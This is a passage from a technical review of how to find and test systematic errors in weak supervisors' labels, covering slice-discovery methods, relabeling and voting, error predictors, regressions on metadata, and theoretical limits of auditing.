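Slice discovery can fail because the embedding does not record the attribute that causes the errors, because it records it in a form that clustering doesn't pick up, or because there are too few errors to show a pattern, and these problems have different remedies.

If the embedding doesn't encode the attribute that the errors share, a better clustering method won't help. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) argues that this should be common with embeddings from deep networks. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, such as a scanner's noise pattern, even if that variation causes errors.

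They therefore computed the Fourier transform of each raw image, which splits it into coarse and fine patterns, and recorded the average strength at each level of detail. Then they clustered the X-rays by the shape of this profile, without using any information about errors. The classifier's performance varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of diagnoses, in some cases almost twice as much. This test pooled images from four sources, so the clusters could partly have reflected where the X-rays came from, but performance also differed between clusters within single sources.

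Failures can also be grouped by which models fail. *FailureScope* (2026) represents each of 1,253 hard tasks by which of 18 language models succeeded and which failed. This pattern was more informative for grouping failures than the text of the task. The clusters overlapped considerably, with a separation score of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, but none of 1,000 random shuffles of the data scored as high. A team with several weak supervisors could group its gold-labeled items the same way, by which supervisors get them wrong.

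An embedding can also encode an attribute without placing the examples that have it in a cluster. One example is "disagree", a group of online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, embedded with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues found this group much harder to learn than groups defined by identity when they used a linear classifier, which can only divide the embedding with a flat boundary. The linear classifier needed 3,500 annotations to reach 81.0% accuracy. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 85.8% on the same embedding with only 250.

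The embedding therefore contained information about disagreement. The evidence is limited to one group, and the network needed careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues also had an easier task than a blind search, because their annotators already knew which pattern to look for.

Real slices have irregular shapes for other reasons too. When Plumb and colleagues mapped weaknesses documented in earlier studies, some split into several separate clusters. For example, one model failed on neckties without people, and cats wearing ties formed their own cluster. Other slices had no clear boundary or appeared only as scattered outliers.

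Sometimes errors share a simple cause but are not similar overall. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) searches for short programs, called filters, that recognize wrong outputs from their text. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote MLIR, a language used inside compilers, one filter that looked for three nonexistent commands caught 35% of its errors. A general-purpose embedding could easily place programs that share one bad command far apart. The best three of 20 filters caught 51.7% of the errors, which was 70% of what all 20 caught, so the full set missed about a quarter of the errors.

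Finally, there may be too few errors. If the team in the running example searches its 900 gold-labeled items outside the known slices, a slice of 180 items will on average contribute fewer than two of those 900. Two items are too few to show a pattern in any embedding. *GH-ESD* gives an example from object detection, where the proposed pattern "cars occluded severely by trees" had too few examples to confirm or reject. The only remedy is more gold labels, which help most if the team has some idea of which items to label.

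### Newer definitions of coherence

Several methods published since Domino change the criterion for grouping errors into a slice, and each can recover some missed errors but not others.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a method that requires errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". Two errors have the same reason if the same training examples push the model toward both. InfEmbed measures this push by *influence*, the estimated change in the model's loss on a test item if the model were retrained without a given training example.

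Computing every influence would give each item as many numbers as there are training examples, so InfEmbed compresses them to about 100 and clusters those. In the simplest case, which considers only the last layer, the similarity of two items is

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′],

where x and x′ are the items' last-layer representations, y and y′ their true labels coded as vectors, and p and p′ the model's predicted probabilities. The result is large if the model represents the items similarly and errs in the same direction on both. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, InfEmbed put misclassified vine snakes and analog clocks in one slice. The training images most responsible for the errors all contained clock hands, which look like thin snakes.

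InfEmbed can therefore connect errors that an ordinary embedding places far apart. It can also use earlier layers of the network, which may record an attribute that the last layer has discarded. But it needs the supervisor's parameters and training data, so it works when the supervisor is a small model but not when it is a crowd or a set of rules. It also works only on gold-labeled items. Wang and colleagues add that the data searched must contain the kind of error sought, so InfEmbed cannot help when errors are too few.

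Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, address shape more directly. They connect each item to its nearest neighbors in the embedding, which produces a network of links. A slice is coherent if its members have many links to one another. It doesn't have to be round, and can be long or curved as long as its members are neighbors. The method gives each item i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximizes

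Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the loss on the item, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbors of i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much coherence counts against loss. The weights may add up to at most a chosen share of the dataset, and the items with the highest weights form the slice. Since the links come from a pretrained embedding, this method can repair a miss caused by shape but not one caused by an absent attribute.

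*CB-SLICE* replaces the general embedding with a space of named concepts. It requires a *concept bottleneck* model, which derives its answer only from its predictions of concepts such as "medium size" or "lake". The method selects the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and clusters the errors by how strongly the model predicted each one. In a test on a model that added two handwritten digits, it revealed that the model tended to read a 3 on the right as a 2, a weakness the researchers had not built in. The method can recover an attribute that a general embedding lacks, but only if somebody put that attribute on the list of concepts. A team whose supervisor is a crowd would first have to train a concept bottleneck model to imitate the crowd, and could then find only the errors that the model reproduces.

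### How the methods do on recent benchmarks

Most comparisons use *precision at 10*. The method ranks items by how typical they are of a slice, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the slice. This is more lenient than the discovery rate, because a method can score 1.0 while missing most of the slice.

On dcbench, a collection of 1,235 trained models with known slices, Yu and colleagues' method scored between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the cause of the slices. Domino scored 0.36 to 0.53 and PlaneSpot only 0.18 to 0.29. PlaneSpot was the best of the four methods in SpotCheck, so success on one benchmark is weak evidence of success on another. InfEmbed beat Domino on dcbench in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause. In a partial replication of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the slices and PlaneSpot found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's groups were false, compared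 with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

Scores also vary for the same method on the same dataset. In Waterbirds, models confuse land birds and water birds when the background is atypical. *GH-ESD* lists a perfect score for Domino on this test, while *CB-SLICE* gives Domino 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model. One likely reason is that *CB-SLICE* searched a sample of the training data, where atypical backgrounds are rare, rather than the official validation set, where they are not. A team looking for an unknown slice is more likely to be searching data in which that slice is rare. For its own method, *CB-SLICE* reports 0.78 to 0.83 on Waterbirds and 0.95 to 1.00 on the sums of digits, where Domino scored at most 0.44.

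The hardest of the recent tests concerns relations between objects. For *GH-ESD*, researchers at Apple defined 21 patterns of error in object detection, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples. FACTS, an embedding-based method with a perfect score on Waterbirds, scored 0.28. The researchers had to adapt it by marking a whole image as wrong if any object in it was, which probably reduced its accuracy somewhat. *HiBug2*, which tags objects and searches for combinations of tags, scored 0.63, and the new method from *GH-ESD* scored 0.73.

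The new method has a language model propose failure patterns in words and a vision model check which objects fit them. Its patterns matched 90% of the experts' slices, compared with 71% for tags. Patterns from the language model's general knowledge alone scored 0.62, and those from the data alone scored 0.21. The two sets overlapped by just 14%, so each covered slices the other missed.

These figures all come from benchmarks whose slices were defined in advance. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that error slices have no ground truth outside such benchmarks, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate a search for them. In its experiments, fixing one slice also improved the model on other slices with some of the same tags, which suggests that slices with different descriptions can share a cause.

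There is less evidence on language models. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used 4,900 school mathematics problems labeled by the skill each one required. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did badly on five of these skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Across this and other combinations of models and questions, an embedding-based method without access to the labels did not recover the known failure patterns accurately. The researchers also gave GPT-4o, a later model, all the wrongly answered questions and asked it what they had in common. This simpler method scored higher than the embedding-based one in five of seven comparisons. A team whose clusters reveal no pattern can easily try it on their gold-labeled errors, then check any suggested pattern on fresh labels.

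## Testing what the leftover errors depend on

A team whose searches have found no further slice can still test what the leftover errors depend on. The easiest test is to have the weak supervisor label the same items again. Training an error predictor also requires gold labels, which the team already has from the audit. Testing whether errors depend on information outside the input, such as an item's author or date, takes the most effort because the team may have to collect that information first.

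### Repeating the labeling

The audit in the running example found 72 wrong labels outside the slices. The team can have the supervisor label those 72 items again, which takes no new gold labels. About 6 of the new labels will be wrong if every label has an independent 8% chance of being wrong, while all 72 will be wrong if the errors are stable.

Independent errors are easy to remove by voting. A majority of five labels is wrong only if at least three of them are, which happens with probability

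10 · 0.08³ · 0.92² + 5 · 0.08⁴ · 0.92 + 0.08⁵ ≈ 0.0045,

or about 0.5%. Voting would cut the 7,200 leftover errors to about 400. If the errors are stable, all five labels agree and the error rate stays at 8%.

Many supervisors fall between these extremes. Let p(x) be the probability that a fresh label for item x is wrong. The variance of the error indicator then has two parts:

Var(e) = E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] + Var(p(x)).

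*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first part prediction noise and measures it by changing the random seed. The second part, data noise, comes from differences between items, and the items' properties can explain only this part. Suppose that in the hidden-attribute world the supervisor has an independent 80% chance of error each time it labels a member of the hidden group. If it relabeled the 72 items, it would get about 58 wrong again. A majority vote over five labels would be wrong on 94% of the group, which would raise the error rate across the 90,000 items from 8% to 9.4%.

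Rerunning a deterministic model cannot show what caused an error, because the model returns the same label whatever the cause. At a temperature of 0, the setting that removes random sampling, a language model always picks the most probable next token. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. The model returns a label with a probability of 51% as consistently as one with 99%. If a rerun differs from the stored labels, someone may have altered them, but the difference may also have an innocent cause, such as a change in computing infrastructure. Messing cites a study in which infrastructure differences alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature 0.

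The team therefore has to vary how the labels are produced. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing several samples from the same model and prompt, then using several prompts and models. In its demonstrations on business texts, small changes such as a different prompt or model shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. If the labels come from a crowd, the team can send the items to new annotators. A set of fixed rules has nothing to vary, so a team that uses one can skip this test.

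### How stable errors are in practice

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of errors directly. For each question a model got wrong at temperature 0, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original. As models from the Qwen and Llama families grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the number of other errors fell sharply. A more capable supervisor is therefore likely to make fewer errors, with a larger share of them stable.

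Changing the prompt may not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. Kohli computed the average correlation φ between the errors of two models and converted it into a number of effective votes,

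n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

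How often different models make the same mistake depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on trivia and science questions that models answered in their own words, which leaves more ways to be wrong. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters made self-consistent errors.

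An error that disappears when the team switches models probably comes from a weakness in the supervisor. An error that many models share more likely comes from the item itself or from a doubtful gold label. Neither kind has to follow a general pattern. For example, a model may mislabel an item every time because of exact wording that causes no errors on other items. Such an error is stable but still counts as a chance error.

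A known category can explain little of the variation in accuracy. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, differences between categories accounted for only 7.7% of the variance in the models' estimated accuracy, while differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2%. The difficult questions may still have had something in common besides their subject.

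### Predicting errors from different representations

To find out whether stable errors follow a pattern, the team can train an error predictor. It splits the 900 gold-labeled items outside the slices into two random halves, trains on one half and scores the other. The test half will contain about 36 errors and 414 correct labels. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen wrong item above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

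√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

where m is the number of wrong items and n the number of right ones. Here that is 0.050, so the AUC must exceed 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.050, or about 0.60, to differ from guessing at the 5% level.

This test detects strong patterns but usually misses weak ones. A predictor with a true AUC of 0.64 would pass about 80% of the time. If a hidden group caused a tenth of the leftover errors and the rest were chance, a predictor that recognized the group perfectly would have an AUC of only about 0.55 and would pass less than one time in five. Swapping the two halves and averaging the scores uses all 72 errors and lowers the threshold to about 0.57. The two scores are not fully independent, so it is safer to find the threshold by retraining the predictor many times on shuffled errors.

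Comparing representations is more informative than any single score. The team trains one predictor on the search embedding, another on the strong student's activations (the numbers inside its network as it reads the item) and a third on the raw input, such as word counts or pixel statistics. In the hidden-attribute world, the predictor trained on the search embedding would score about 0.5. If the student's activations record the hidden property, a predictor trained on them would score 0.99 once it learned that property, because every wrong item has it and only 2% of the right ones do.

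If only the activations and the raw input predict the errors, the search embedding didn't capture the pattern, and the team should repeat the search with a different one. If the search embedding also predicts them, it captured the pattern but the clustering missed it. The team should train both a linear classifier and a small neural network as predictors, since the earlier experiment with "disagree" comments showed how much a linear classifier can miss.

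In a similar comparison, Tan and colleagues trained small networks to detect the errors of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using its own activations, those of another model that read the same questions and answers, or both. For self-consistent errors on science questions, the AUC was 0.825 with Qwen's activations, 0.874 with those of a Llama model ten times as large, and 0.879 with both. A smaller Llama model's activations scored 0.813 alone, but adding them to Qwen's raised the AUC to 0.845. Another model's activations can thus contain information about an error that the supervisor's own activations lack. Across the models tested, methods that relied only on how much repeated answers varied scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is roughly chance or worse.

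For the student's activations to be useful, the student should read the weak label together with the item, as the second model did in that experiment. The team should record the activations before the student trains on the weak labels, because afterwards the student may have learned the errors as correct answers.

Several other precautions apply to all three predictors:

- With three tests, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons moves the threshold from 0.60 to about 0.62.
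- Scores of 0.63 and 0.58 don't show that one representation is better. The team should compare the predictors on the same test items and compute an interval for the difference.
- The weak label alone may predict errors. In Kohli's experiment, wrongly answering "contradiction" made up 51% of the confusions on pairs that all nine models got wrong, though only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. A predictor that sees only the weak label is therefore a useful baseline.

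### Relating errors to outside information

Errors can depend on something outside the input. A supervisor that reads only a comment's text can still have different error rates for different authors. This can happen because authors have habits of expression that the supervisor misreads, or because the correct label depends on context missing from the comment, such as whether two people are joking. When a crowd supplies the labels, errors can also depend on which annotator labeled the comment.

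The test is a regression of the errors on whatever the team has recorded about each item. An F-test then checks whether the recorded variables together explain more of the variation than chance would:

F = (R² / k) / ((1 − R²) / (n − k − 1)),

where R² is the share of the variance in the errors that the variables explain, k is the number of variables and n the number of observations. If the errors have nothing to do with the variables, F is about 1 on average.

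Social scientists have a further reason to run this test. If they study how a label varies with, say, medical treatment, errors that also vary with treatment will distort the result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a regression on such labels is unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of the variables under study. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause severe bias if its errors are related to those variables.

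*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists hand-coded 789 of the interviews, marking each answer for themes such as religious aspirations or a lack of money. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 then coded the answers, using detailed instructions and four worked examples per theme. For comparison, the researchers trained small classifiers on the sociologists' codes, using a method called iQual.

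For each of 19 themes, they regressed the errors in 667 interviews on 12 variables, including refugee status, age, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. With 19 tests, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance.

| Source of labels | Themes with p < 0.05 | Themes left after correcting for 19 tests | Largest F | R² for that theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 6 | 7.1 | 12% |
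| Llama 2, chat version | 8 | 6 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Llama 2, base version | 8 | 3 | 5.3 | 9% |
| iQual | 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 5% |

These dependencies changed substantive conclusions. According to ChatGPT's labels, parents expressed low educational ambitions more often if their eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' labels showed no such difference.

The language models are old, and the interviews were a difficult case, so the frequency of significant results may not carry over to current models. Even in the strongest case, the 12 variables explained only 15% of the variance. The regression also doesn't identify a cause. For example, the transcribers put the Rohingya interviews into Bengali before software translated them into English, and the extra step could have made some of them harder to code.

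Ashwin and colleagues used signed errors, which distinguish labels that a model adds wrongly from labels that it misses. Signed errors can reveal that a model adds a theme too often for men and misses it too often for women. But if both mistakes are equally common within a group, they cancel out, so a team that wants to detect any dependence should also regress the plain error indicator e.

In the running example, a single well-chosen variable would show what the errors depend on. The error rate is an even 8% across the embedding, but once the team records the hidden attribute for its 900 gold-labeled items, it finds 72 errors among the 90 items that have the attribute and none among the other 810. The attribute explains 78% of the variance in the errors.

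A rough proxy would be enough to detect the problem. Suppose the team recorded only where each item came from. Suppose also that the hidden group makes up 20% of the items from one source and 5% of those from another. If the first source supplied 300 of the 900 items, the team would find about 48 errors there (16%) and 24 among the other 600 (4%), a far larger difference than chance would explain. The source would not be the cause, but the team could look for the cause among the first source's items.

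Even if the leftover errors are associated with an outside variable, the search embedding may still contain that attribute, because clustering could have missed it. To check, the team can add the score of the embedding-based error predictor to the regression. If the outside variables still predict the errors, they contain information that the predictor did not get from the embedding.

When the weak supervisor is a crowd, the annotator's identity is an obvious variable to include, and it could also expose a saboteur. Comparing annotators' error rates is fair only if items were assigned at random. Otherwise, an annotator who received the hardest items would look careless. If there are many annotators, each may have too few gold-labeled items for a reliable error rate.

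Small samples can hide what errors depend on. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) reports that a language model classifying uses of the English verb "consider" made 14 errors in one task and 12 in another. It reports no clustering by decade. But if errors in the first task had been twice as common in one half of the period as in the other, a standard test on 14 errors would have detected the difference about 11% of the time.

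*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, with both true labels and language-model labels. Nearly half of the comparisons grouped texts by recorded information, such as male or female. Messing reports that labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for 31% of the hypotheses. Some of these conclusions would have been wrong even if the labeling errors had been unrelated to the groups, because random errors can hide a real difference.

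### Decomposing annotation error

Two methods from 2026 divide annotation error into parts, which can help a team decide which test to run. Messing fits a statistical model to labels from every combination of several items, prompts and judge models, with repeated runs. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating. Differences between judges that varied from item to item added 16.7%, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. For that benchmark, money would have been better spent on adding judges than on relabeling with new prompts.

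Messing's safety analysis uses no gold labels, so it measures how much labels vary, not how often they are wrong. A team with gold labels can fit the same model to whether each label is wrong. The variance between items then represents errors that the supervisors share, and the variance specific to each item-supervisor pair represents that supervisor's stable errors. Variation between repeated runs is the part that voting can remove.

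Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors due to an ambiguous task from errors due to the model. They had two graduate students label 40 items in each of four educational tasks, with the same instructions as the models. If people make errors at rate h and the model at rate m, the method attributes

m · h / (h + m)

to the task and the rest to the model. It does this separately for near misses, where the label is one step away from the correct one on an ordered scale, and for larger mistakes. Near misses suggest that the instructions need examples near the boundary between two categories, and larger mistakes that they need a better definition of the concept.

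They report that replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 mainly reduced model-specific errors and left task errors almost unchanged. The formula partly guarantees this result. If people are wrong on 20% of items and the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the estimated task error falls only from 13.3% to 12%, and the formula counts the other 8.7 points as a reduction in model-specific error. The formula also doesn't measure whether people and the model fail on the same items. A team can measure this directly by giving new annotators the 72 wrong items, mixed with correctly labeled ones, and counting how often they repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

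In political science, the texts that are difficult for models seem to be difficult for people too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with three trained coders and 165 crowd workers on material from 14 published papers. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people, and clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among both people and the more capable models. Some apparent errors on such texts may be defensible readings. But ambiguity isn't always the main reason that models fail together. When Kohli sorted sentence pairs into three levels of human disagreement, those levels accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

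Papers differ in which errors they call random. Fang and colleagues list ambiguous text as a source of random error, whereas Xu, Liu and colleagues call errors from ambiguity systematic and model-specific errors random. An error that either paper calls random may therefore still depend on a property that an error predictor could learn.

### From test results to kinds of error

The following table assumes that each positive result is statistically clear and has held up on fresh data.

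| Result | Likely kind of error | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels are usually right where the first label was wrong | Chance errors from the supervisor's own randomness | Take a majority of several labels |
| Errors persist across models, and people disagree on the same items | Ambiguous items or doubtful gold labels | Clarify the instructions and recheck the gold labels |
| The search embedding predicts the errors | A slice that the clustering missed | Search the same embedding with another method |
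| Only the student's activations or the raw input predict the errors | A hidden attribute that is present in the input | Search again with a representation that predicts them |
| Errors vary with outside information, even after allowing for the embedding | A hidden attribute for which the outside information may be a proxy | Record the attribute or a closer proxy |
| Errors are concentrated in one annotator's randomly assigned items | Carelessness, misunderstanding or planted errors | Review that annotator's labels |
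| Errors are stable, but no test finds a pattern | Chance errors, an unrecorded attribute or carefully planted errors | Use a correction that doesn't require locating the errors |

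## Why a failed search cannot rule out hidden structure

If a weak supervisor's errors are stable but no test finds a pattern in them, the cause may be an attribute the team didn't record or a combination of attributes it did record.

Suppose that two attributes, A and B, occur independently, each in half of the 90,000 items outside the known slices. If the items are online comments, A could mean that a comment is long and B that it contains a quotation. Suppose also that the weak supervisor mislabels 16% of the items that have exactly one of the two attributes (an *exclusive-or*) and labels the rest of the 90,000 correctly.

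| Wrong labels | B present | B absent | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present | 0 of 22,500 | 3,600 of 22,500 | 8% |
| A absent | 3,600 of 22,500 | 0 of 22,500 | 8% |
| Error rate | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The error rate is 8% whether A is present or absent, and the same is true of B. A regression of the errors on A and B explains none of the variance, and a linear error predictor has an AUC of 0.5 whatever weights it gives them. Yet the items with exactly one attribute have an error rate 16 points above the rest, which exceeds the 10-point margin for a slice. If the team tabulates the errors by A and B together, all 72 errors in its gold sample will fall in two of the four cells. Adding the product of A and B to the regression would also reveal the pattern, raising the explained share of the variance from zero to about 9%.

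The example adapts one about discrimination from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). In the original, a population is split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects this to a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors over its seniority system. The court did not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, as opposed to women or Black people in general, partly because the judge worried that protected groups would proliferate.

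### Enough labels, too many groups

With two attributes, the remedy is to check pairs. Now suppose the team has recorded 100 attributes, again independent and each present in half of the items, and five of them matter. The supervisor mislabels 16% of the items that have an odd number of those five attributes and none of the items that have an even number. Mathematicians call such a rule a *parity*.

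Any group defined by four or fewer attributes has an error rate of exactly 8%. This is true even when all four are among the five attributes that matter, because the fifth is still equally likely to be present or absent. A search that starts with single attributes and extends only the promising ones therefore finds none to extend. To find the pattern by trial, the team has to check sets of five attributes, and there are 75,287,520 of those.

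Surprisingly, gold labels are not the main obstacle. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent observations between 0 and 1 misses its true value by t or more. The chance is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The union bound adds up this chance over all M groups, and the total stays below δ if

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2t²).

With M = 75,287,520, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.02, n is about 27,300. That many gold labels would let the team estimate the share of items that are both in a group and wrong, to within 2 percentage points for all 75 million groups at once. This is just precise enough, because the share is 8% for the right set of five attributes and 4% for every other set.

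The formula is also pessimistic here because it has to cover every possible pattern of errors, whereas in this example every error obeys the rule. A wrong set of five has only a 1 in 2⁷² chance of matching all 72 errors in the audit, so the team's existing labels contain enough information to identify the right set.

The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the work of checking the groups grows in proportion to their number. Choosing ten attributes out of 1,000 gives about 2.6 × 10²³ groups, for which the formula gives about 72,000 labels, less than three times as many as before. A computer that checks a million groups a second would finish the smaller problem in 75 seconds and the larger one in about 8 billion years. Kearns and colleagues describe the same contrast between statistical and computational requirements. They also cover infinite families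 of groups, for which the number of labels depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly it can divide a set of items.

A computer can sometimes find the attributes that matter without trying every group. In the parity example, each wrong item has an odd number of these attributes, which gives an exact equation. With slightly more than 100 wrong items, a computer could solve the equations almost instantly. But if even a few of the errors have other causes, some of the equations are false and the direct solution fails. Whether a fast method exists depends on the details of the problem, and a general answer has to come from learning theory.

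### Finding a bad group is a learning problem

Kearns and colleagues use the word *auditing* for the search for a badly treated group in a given family. They rate a group by its size times the gap between its rate and the overall rate. With the error indicator in place of their classifier's decision, the score of a group g is

u(g) = P(g) · |P(e = 1 | g) − P(e = 1)|.

The group with exactly one of A and B scores 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. The hidden group from the running example, a tenth of the items with an 80% error rate, scores 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072. The score includes size because nobody can reliably estimate the error rate of a tiny group. If the family contains a group that scores at least γ, an auditing algorithm must, with high probability, return a group that scores at least a somewhat lower threshold γ′. It must also run in polynomial time, so its running time can't grow exponentially with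 the size of the problem.

They prove that an algorithm for auditing yields one for *weak agnostic learning*, and vice versa, with some loss in the thresholds. In weak agnostic learning, some rule in a family predicts a yes-or-no label better than chance, and the learner must find a rule that also beats chance, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the family has to be perfect.

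The reason is that membership of a group can serve as a prediction that the weak label is wrong. Suppose that half of all labels are wrong, which is the case the theorem covers. For a group with more errors than average, this prediction is correct with probability

½ + 2 · u(g).

A group therefore has more errors than average exactly when membership in it predicts errors better than chance. If a group has fewer errors than average, the items outside it have more, so they are the group to look at.

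Errors are rarer in the running example, but the team can give the wrong items as a whole the same weight as the correct ones. If r is the overall error rate, the prediction's accuracy on the reweighted data is

½ + u(g) / (2r(1 − r)).

For the exclusive-or group, with r = 0.08, this is about 77%. Rarer errors don't make the search easier in general. If half the labels in a hard problem are wrong, correcting 84% of the errors at random would leave an error rate of 8% and the same pattern, only fainter.

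Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, and so auditing is too. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are data distributions for which no polynomial-time auditing algorithm works, even for simple families of groups. Examples are the family of groups defined by a list of shared attributes, such as "long, contains a quotation and mentions a price", and the family of *halfspaces*, groups that lie on one side of a flat boundary. No fast search over these families is therefore guaranteed to find a bad group whenever one exists.

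### How much the hardness matters in practice

Machine learning works in practice despite worst-case results, and Kearns and colleagues stress that their equivalence holds for each distribution separately. If logistic regression, boosting or a neural network can learn to predict the errors in a particular dataset, the same method can audit that dataset. Kearns and colleagues searched for unfair groups in a dataset on crime in communities, using simple regressions and groups defined by a linear threshold on 18 attributes. Although the problem is hard in theory, the search worked well enough for them to train classifiers with roughly equal false-positive rates across these groups. The same argument supports using error predictors as a practical test.

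A search supports a conclusion much better when it finds a suspicious group than when it finds nothing. A team can confirm a group on fresh gold labels, however it found the group, but it has no comparable check on a search that found nothing. Hsu and colleagues point out that linear regression does not guarantee finding the worst group, even in principle. Optimization software could search for that group directly, but part of its speed comes from non-rigorous shortcuts, so it can fail to find a group that exists.

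The search can be hard even when the data are well behaved. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow independent normal distributions. If the boundary of each halfspace must pass through the center of the data, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a group nearly as bad as the worst one, for any fixed level of precision. If the boundary can lie anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether a bad halfspace exists. The proof assumes the hardness of *learning with errors*, a problem on which cryptographers have based encryption schemes.

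Their hard case divides the space of attributes into thin parallel stripes at right angles to a secret direction. Labels in every second stripe are wrong, apart from some blurring at the edges. A halfspace whose boundary follows the edge of a stripe contains slightly more wrong labels than it would if the errors were random. This excess shrinks only slowly as the number of attributes grows, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish the stripes from random errors without knowing the secret direction.

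*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) also reports hardness results for learning with centered halfspaces. It notes that most progress on auditing has been for families with few enough groups to check each one.

Parities and secret stripes are unlikely causes of a real supervisor's mistakes. A small model is more likely to fail on a rare topic or an unusual format, and a search over simple groups has a fair chance of finding such a pattern. A failed search is therefore evidence against simple causes among the recorded attributes, but very weak evidence against complicated ones.

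### What any thorough search leaves behind

Theorists have also worked out what errors look like after a search has found everything it can. The main ideas come from fairness research, and *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) connects them to older results on computational complexity.

Let F be a family of tests. Each test f gives every item a number between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case f(x) is 1 if x belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise. Let p(x) be an estimate of the probability that the weak label of x is wrong. The estimate is *multiaccurate* if, for every test f in F,

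|E[f(x) · (e(x) − p(x))]| ≤ ε.

For tests that describe groups, this means that the predicted number of errors in each group is close to the actual number. The estimate is *multicalibrated* if the same is true separately among the items that receive each prediction v:

|E[f(x) · (e(x) − v) | p(x) = v]| ≤ ε.

The second condition, multicalibration, is stricter. Suppose that half of the items have an error rate of 4% and the other half 12%, but p predicts 12% for the first half and 4% for the second. The average prediction of 8% is still correct, so p is multiaccurate if no test in F separates the halves. It is not multicalibrated for a small ε, because the items with a predicted rate of 4% have an actual rate of 12%.

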